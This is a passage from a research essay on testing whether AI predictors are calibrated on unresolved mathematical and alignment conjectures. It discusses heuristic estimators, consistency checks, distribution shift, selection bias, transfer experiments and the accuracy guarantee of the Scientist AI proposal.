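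Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no digits calculated, each one averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes it to 5 + 19 × 4.5, or 90.5. Before seeing the proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, since the possible digits would move it up and down equally. In symbols, if G is the estimator, Y the quantity, and Π′ a part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

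G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second condition, error orthogonality, roughly requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error and any other estimate it makes from the same arguments or fewer. If the correlation were not zero, adding a multiple of the other estimate to the original one would reduce the error.

An estimator might satisfy the first condition by a trick. Whenever the question is about its own later estimate, it could just return its present one. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether their new conditions rule out anything that the older ones allow. They therefore tried an external standard, under which errors must average out over a specified collection of problems. This ran into two obstacles:

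- For one simple problem, the average product of several correlated random quantities, they proved that finding the right weights for combining two estimates is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them is exactly accurate. An approximate combination is feasible if the two estimates don't overlap too much.
- For the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs), the combination that meets the standard can give absurd answers. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0 but the estimate is negative, although no matrix without negative entries has a negative permanent.

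They concluded that this external standard was unlikely to succeed. ARC has since made progress on narrower problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of wide, untrained neural networks with much less computation than running them on random inputs. But there is still no general method for assigning credences to conjectures.

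### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a predictor has these credences and never changes them:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| P = NP | 0.98 |
| P ≠ NP | 0.02 |
| NP = coNP | 0.99 |
| NP ≠ coNP | 0.01 |

The predictor's credences in each claim and its negation add up to 1. P = NP implies NP = coNP, and the predictor gives NP = coNP the higher credence, as it should. It could give the same answers in French, and it passes every drift test because its credences never change. But if NP ≠ coNP, as many theorists believe, it is almost certain of the wrong answer on all four claims, and its Brier score is 0.97. Andrews and Sarkar also argue that consistent forecasts can be badly wrong, using the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

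A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a predictor assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, the credences sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so at least one is off by 0.05 or more from any consistent pair, whatever is later discovered about the claim. The test cannot show which credence is worse. If the two credences came from differently worded questions, the failure also shows that irrelevant differences in wording affect the predictor's answers, so a researcher who had asked only once would have unknowingly relied on an answer affected by the wording.

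Developers could also train a predictor to be consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on limiting the guaranteed losses, and Bengio and colleagues describe removing inconsistencies as a driving force in their own training process. It is uncertain whether this would make credences more accurate. In the closest experiment so far, Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's answers without retraining it. They had the model answer several related questions, adjusted the answers until they agreed, and repeated the procedure up to four times. This reduced violations of the targeted rules, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

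Training might do better, because it could connect uncertain claims to known facts. If a predictor is sure of a theorem and sees that the theorem implies a further claim, it must accept that claim to be consistent. But a conjecture is open because nobody has found a chain of implications to it from known theorems, so consistency constrains open claims least. A predictor could satisfy the remaining constraints by becoming more accurate or by making its mistakes agree with each other.

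Developers who train for consistency should therefore keep some kinds of test out of training, as with the generators. For example, they could train on negation and rewording, and test on conditional credences and drift. They should also check whether the Brier score improves on conjectures that mathematicians resolve after training ends. If only the consistency scores improve, the training has made the predictor's errors harder to find.

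## Whether calibration on known mathematics carries over to new alignment claims

Suppose a predictor has done well on resolved conjectures, generated statements and consistency tests. Researchers then describe a new training scheme, and the predictor gives 0.9 to the claim that the scheme is safe. To take that figure at face value, they need an argument like this:

1. The predictor is calibrated on the claims that testers have scored.
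2. New alignment claims resemble those claims in every way that affects how often the predictor is right.
3. Therefore the predictor is calibrated on new alignment claims.

The tests described so far support only the first premise. Stated exactly, the second premise is that, for every credence c, alignment claims assigned c are true as often as tested claims assigned c.

Distribution shift is any difference between the claims used for testing and the claims people will rely on. It causes miscalibration only if it changes how often claims at a given credence are true. If alignment claims are harder than ordinary conjectures, for example, a good predictor will give them less extreme credences, which can still match how often the claims are true.

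### A calibrated band that hides a failure

Suppose a test includes 1,000 claims to which the predictor gives 0.9. Most are like textbook exercises, but some are novel.

| Kind of claim | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook-like | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Novel | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The band is perfectly calibrated, but only because the textbook-like claims include 64 more true ones than a credence of 0.9 implies, and the novel claims include 64 fewer.

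If all alignment claims are of the novel kind, only 58% of those given a probability of 0.9 will be true. The average squared error of these predictions will be about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. A larger test with the same mixture would only confirm the overall 90% more precisely. Scoring the novel claims separately, as multicalibration requires, would reveal the problem, but the tester has to think of the distinction first.

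### Reweighting the tested claims

A tester who knows how the mixtures differ can correct for the difference with weights, as she would for unequal resolution rates. Suppose that 30% of the alignment claims given 0.9 are textbook-like and 70% are novel. She weights each tested claim by its kind's share of the alignment claims divided by that kind's share of the tested claims, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for textbook-like claims and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for novel ones. The 784 true textbook-like claims then count as 294 and the 116 true novel claims as 406, for a total of 700 out of 1,000. She should therefore expect 70% of these alignment claims to be true. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 390 equally weighted claims.

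This weighting works only if novel claims about alignment are true as often as novel claims in the test. Every kind of alignment claim must also appear in the test. If only two of the 1,000 tested claims were novel, the estimate for 70% of the alignment claims would depend on two outcomes. If none were, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

If the test lacks some kinds of alignment claims, the tester can only put bounds on the share of all alignment claims that are true. Suppose 40% of the alignment claims are of a kind that the test lacks, and she expects 70% of the others to be true. The overall share could then be anywhere from 42%, if none of the untested kind are true, to 82%, if all of them are.

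In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a language model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%. With a threshold chosen on easy questions, a Qwen model had an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. According to the paper, choosing the right threshold requires examples as difficult as the target questions.

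### How alignment claims differ

Alignment theory has a small literature, so the lack of a refutation is weaker evidence for a conjecture there than for a famous mathematical problem. Suppose each person-year of work has a 5% chance of refuting a false conjecture. After one person-year, 95% of false conjectures remain unrefuted, but after 100 person-years only 0.6% do. Ignoring the possibility of proofs, the lack of a refutation should raise a credence of 0.5 to only 0.51 after one person-year, but to 0.994 after 100. A predictor that has learned from famous problems to assign high credence to unrefuted conjectures will therefore assign too much to new ones. ARC's conjecture that analysing a computation's structure always beats sampling had received about one person-year of work when an AI model refuted it.

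People may also believe alignment conjectures for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center, for example, writes that its reason for believing the no-coincidence conjecture is quite different from the usual reasons for believing conjectures in complexity theory. A predictor's good record on complexity theory might therefore show little about how well it weighs the intuition behind the no-coincidence principle.

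Definitions in alignment are also new. Thousands of theorems describe how prime numbers behave, but an alignment concept introduced last year may appear in only a few blog posts, and its definition may still be changing. The Alignment Research Center says it is not committed to its formulation of the no-coincidence conjecture and would want to revise it if a clever use of sampling made the conjecture trivial. Such changes can also widen the formalization gap.

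Alignment claims also offer few cases to test. Computers can check Goldbach's conjecture for one even number after another, but nobody can test a claim about future AI systems on systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can test smaller models, though these may not be typical of larger ones.

Finally, much of the writing about an alignment claim comes from people with a stake in it. Natural latents are one example. They are meant to help explain when agents with different models of the world will share concepts. Suppose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Temperature is a natural latent if two conditions hold approximately:

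- Once the temperature is known, the mirror and the skin give no further information about each other.
- Either one alone gives all the information about the temperature that both together would give.

Such a latent is stochastic if the observations leave its exact value uncertain, and deterministic if either observation alone nearly determines its value. For example, "cold enough to fog the mirror" might be a deterministic latent. The conjecture was that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error.

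The researchers who proposed the conjecture offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025. In August they published a proof themselves in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They wrote that the problem had been a severe bottleneck and that nearly all their later work on the subject would build on the result. Readers congratulated them, and they based a paper, *Natural Latents*, on the proof. They later added a note to the paper saying that the proof had a fatal flaw. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported counterexamples in which the error from one step of the proof was unbounded, but it still expressed belief in the conjecture, based on numerical evidence. A new proof followed in August 2026.

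A predictor that took the first announcement as decisive would have been right about the conjecture and wrong about the step. LawZero plans to record such announcements as statements by particular people, which could help if the predictor has enough examples to learn how reliable they are.

There is good reason to expect some calibration to carry over for formal statements, because alignment theorems use ordinary probability, information theory and calculus, and logic is the same in every field. A predictor could break an unfamiliar conjecture into lemmas that resemble the claims in its tests, but the lemmas still have to be right. For example, the faulty step in the natural latents proof was itself a statement in information theory.

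### Choosing the scheme with the highest credence

Researchers will pursue the alignment schemes that the predictor rates most highly rather than a random sample, and this selection favors claims whose probability the predictor has overestimated.

Suppose 60% of schemes of a certain kind work, but the predictor cannot distinguish them from those that fail. It is equally likely to give each scheme a credence of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so its average credence of 0.6 is correct. The table shows what happens when researchers choose the scheme with the highest credence.

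| Schemes compared | Average credence in the chosen scheme | Chance that it works | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the schemes differed in quality and the predictor could partly detect the differences, the scheme with the highest credence would be better than a random choice, but its credence would still tend to be too high. The same overestimation can happen when a researcher rewrites one proposal ten times and keeps the version the predictor rates highest.

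Selection would be harmless if the predictor were calibrated at every credence on independent alignment claims. Then 80% of the schemes given 0.8 would work, however many others the researchers had rejected. The predictor in the example is calibrated only on average, so selection can still cause harm. Testers can check for this problem by dividing resolved claims into random groups of ten and scoring only the claim with the highest credence in each group.

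### Experiments on transfer

Experiments with language models show that calibration can transfer well to one new set of questions and badly to another. In 2022, Lin and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model, trained on addition and subtraction, on questions with several correct answers. Its median accuracy rose from 21% to 65%, and its stated confidence was too low. They also trained a version whose confidence was the probability it gave to the word "True" after its answer. Of the methods they compared, this version had the lowest calibration error on multiplication and division (0.071) but the highest on questions with several answers (0.384).

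*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied how well a correction learned on one set of mathematics questions works on another. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82% of the questions in GSM8K but only 35% of those in the harder GSMHard. The team measured the model's confidence by the average probability it gave to the tokens in its final answer, then learned a rule for adjusting that confidence. The table gives approximate calibration errors.

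| Source of the correction | Error on GSM8K | Error on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| GSMHard | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The correction learned on the easy set reduced the calibration error on the hard set but left most of it. The correction learned on the hard set about doubled the model's calibration error on the easy set. Moving a correction between models could do even more damage. One learned on a Qwen model increased Llama's error on GSM8K by 0.46. An older predictor's record may therefore be a poor basis for correcting a newer one.

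Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models on mathematics problems to state calibrated confidence in their answers, then tested them on other subjects. These are their calibration errors:

| Questions | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.082 | 0.111 |
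| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.296 | 0.399 |

Both models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The larger model was better calibrated on mathematics and science but worse on the other two sets. A variant of the smaller model had a slightly lower calibration error on mathematics, 0.024, but a higher error on all three other sets, including 0.529 on SimpleQA. Someone choosing between the smaller model and this variant by calibration on mathematics would have picked the variant, which transferred worse. The mathematics figures also make the models look somewhat better calibrated than they are, because the team used the same test questions to decide which stage of training to keep.

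Other results are more encouraging. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that reduced calibration error by an average of 13.9 percentage points when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. The benefit was smaller when one of the two sets covered obscure subjects. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a correction learned on reading questions improved one measure of calibration on a general knowledge test by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for a correction learned on that test itself, though the 0.11 figure varied widely between models.

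But a correction can also make calibration worse on new questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that worked well on questions like those it had learned from, but did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities when transferred between two sets of mathematics questions. Image classifiers can also be less well calibrated on new data. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier of handwritten and printed digits had a calibration error of about 1.5% on the kinds of image it was trained on and 16.2% on another collection.

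The language model studies measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions that people could already answer. They don't show how large the error would be on alignment conjectures, but a change in difficulty within elementary mathematics was enough to cause errors larger than the 0.32 in the invented example.

### The Scientist AI guarantee

Bengio and colleagues state their accuracy guarantee for the questions that people will put to the predictor after training, rather than for a test set. If alignment claims are among those questions, the guarantee covers them. It depends on Assumption 4.13, which says that the predictor converges to the ideal posterior on such questions as training continues. More precisely, let Qₜ be the predictor's answer after t steps of training and P the posterior. The assumption is that there is a margin δₜ, shrinking to zero, such that the share of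 questions with

|Qₜ − P| > δₜ

also shrinks to zero.

It follows that the predictor becomes epistemically cautious. With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer violates caution only if it is more than 0.05 from the posterior. Once δₜ is below 0.05, every violation misses the posterior by more than δₜ, and the share of answers that miss by that much shrinks to zero.

Bengio and colleagues argue, in discussing their safety theorem, that their approach turns generalization into an optimization problem. The training target is the posterior for every question, including questions unlike the data, so the predictor needs more computing power rather than more data to reach it.

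This reply identifies the right set of questions, but it assumes without evidence that calibration transfers. Low error on the questions that developers can check does not show that the predictor is close to the posterior on alignment claims. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe neural networks' immediate guesses as potentially brittle on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that the Explainer's chains of reasoning will improve generalization, and they leave corrections for finite data and computing power outside the paper's scope.

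The guarantee holds on average over questions (Remark 4.15), so after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested before. Questions about new alignment schemes could easily be among the rare ones. If people ask a million questions and 100 of them concern new schemes, the predictor could be overconfident about all 100 and still violate caution on only 0.01% of questions.

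The paper recommends wide safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. However, to set a margin for alignment claims, developers would need a bound on the predictor's error for those claims in particular. Abstaining doesn't protect against overconfident answers, because it helps only when the predictor expresses its uncertainty. The paper also doesn't cover adversarial questions, and searching through thousands of schemes for the one with the highest credence can have a similar effect to asking such questions, even if no one intends it.

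*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that the predictor could not discover new causal relationships from recorded data alone, because the same correlations can have several causal explanations. Telling them apart requires either taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answers that a system relying on these assumptions would be an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

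This objection has little force for formal conjectures, since a predictor can learn from proofs and from the results of running programs. It is more serious for claims about how a new kind of AI system would behave once deployed. Bengio and colleagues require training on questions about interventions, and they assume that the mechanisms behind future events were also behind past ones. That assumption is least secure for a system unlike any built before.

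### Leaving out fields and measuring distance

Testers can check whether calibration carries over from one field to another by grouping resolved claims by field, fitting any calibration correction on all fields but one, and scoring the predictor on the field they left out. They repeat this for every field. Leaving a field out of the correction takes little compute, but leaving it out of the predictor's training requires training a new copy.

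If the tester measures calibration error in ten fields, an eleventh field drawn at random from the same collection has a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest error. Alignment theory can't be treated as a random draw because it is newer and smaller than most fields, so the tester also needs to know whether errors grow as fields become less familiar.

She should therefore choose a measure of distance before seeing any results. It could be the number of earlier papers, the age of the definitions, or how easily a simple classifier can tell a field's claims from those in number theory. She can then plot calibration error against distance. Recent branches of learning theory, cryptography and game theory would be especially useful because they have new definitions but some resolved conjectures.

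The pattern may not continue smoothly. In the results of Finlay and colleagues, the larger model's calibration error was similar for mathematics and advanced science, but more than four times as large on general knowledge and 16 times as large on difficult facts. The first two subjects alone would have suggested that its calibration hardly depended on the subject. If alignment claims are further from mathematics than every tested field, extrapolating from those fields gives only a guess about calibration on alignment claims.

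The test should vary difficulty separately from distance, since a field may look distant only because its claims are harder. As in the experiment with the Qwen model, a different system should rate the difficulty, so that the ratings do not depend on the confidence being tested.

### A pilot set from alignment theory

The most direct test uses alignment claims that have already been proved or refuted. For example, Scott Garrabrant asked in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) whether some topological space can be mapped continuously onto the set of all continuous functions from that space to the interval [0, 1]. Each point would represent an agent, and each function a way of responding to other agents. *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* (2020) gave a negative answer for spaces with the standard topology on their functions. The original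 question allowed some choice of setting, so a test item has to specify the setting.

The table adds results from the theories of logical induction, heuristic estimators and circuits to this problem and the natural latents claims.

| Claim | Put forward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| For every deductive process, some computable market is a logical inductor | 2016 | True, 2016 |
| Some topological space maps continuously onto its functions to [0, 1] | March 2017 | False, 2020 |
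| Some heuristic estimator improves its estimate with every valid argument | 2022 | False, 2022 |
| The no-coincidence principle holds for triangles in random networks | By 2023 | True, by 2023 |
| Wide, deep, random ReLU networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs | 2025 | False, 2025 |
| A stochastic natural latent implies a comparable deterministic one | By April 2025 | True, August 2026 |
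| The disputed step in the first natural latents proof has bounded error | By August 2025 | False, by January 2026 |
| Structural analysis can always give a strictly better estimate than sampling | By 2026 | False, 2026 |

Five of the eight claims are false, but we can't infer from this how often alignment conjectures in general are false, because these eight were precise enough for someone to settle. Some first appeared in print together with their answers. The eight are also not independent, because the natural latents conjecture and the step in its proof are related, and half of the claims come from ARC or from work on its conjectures. A model whose training ended in mid-2025 would suit the pilot better than a current one, because its training data would not include the answers to the last three.

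Even if the eight claims were independent, a perfect result would be weak evidence of calibration. If the predictor gave 0.9 to the correct answer each time, its error rate on such claims could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The pilot could reveal a very large failure, though. A calibrated predictor that gave 0.9 to eight answers would get three or more wrong only about 4% of the time. If only 58% of such answers were right, as in the invented example, this would happen about 73% of the time.

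A somewhat larger set could also support a rough correction. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough to improve calibration substantially, although these were separate questions from a single source. To collect 50 alignment claims, researchers could state each new conjecture in Lean, record the predictor's credence in it, and only then give it to an AI prover. They should count an outcome only after a computer has checked the proof. Without this check, a tester who accepted the first natural latents proof in August 2025 would have marked its faulty step as true.
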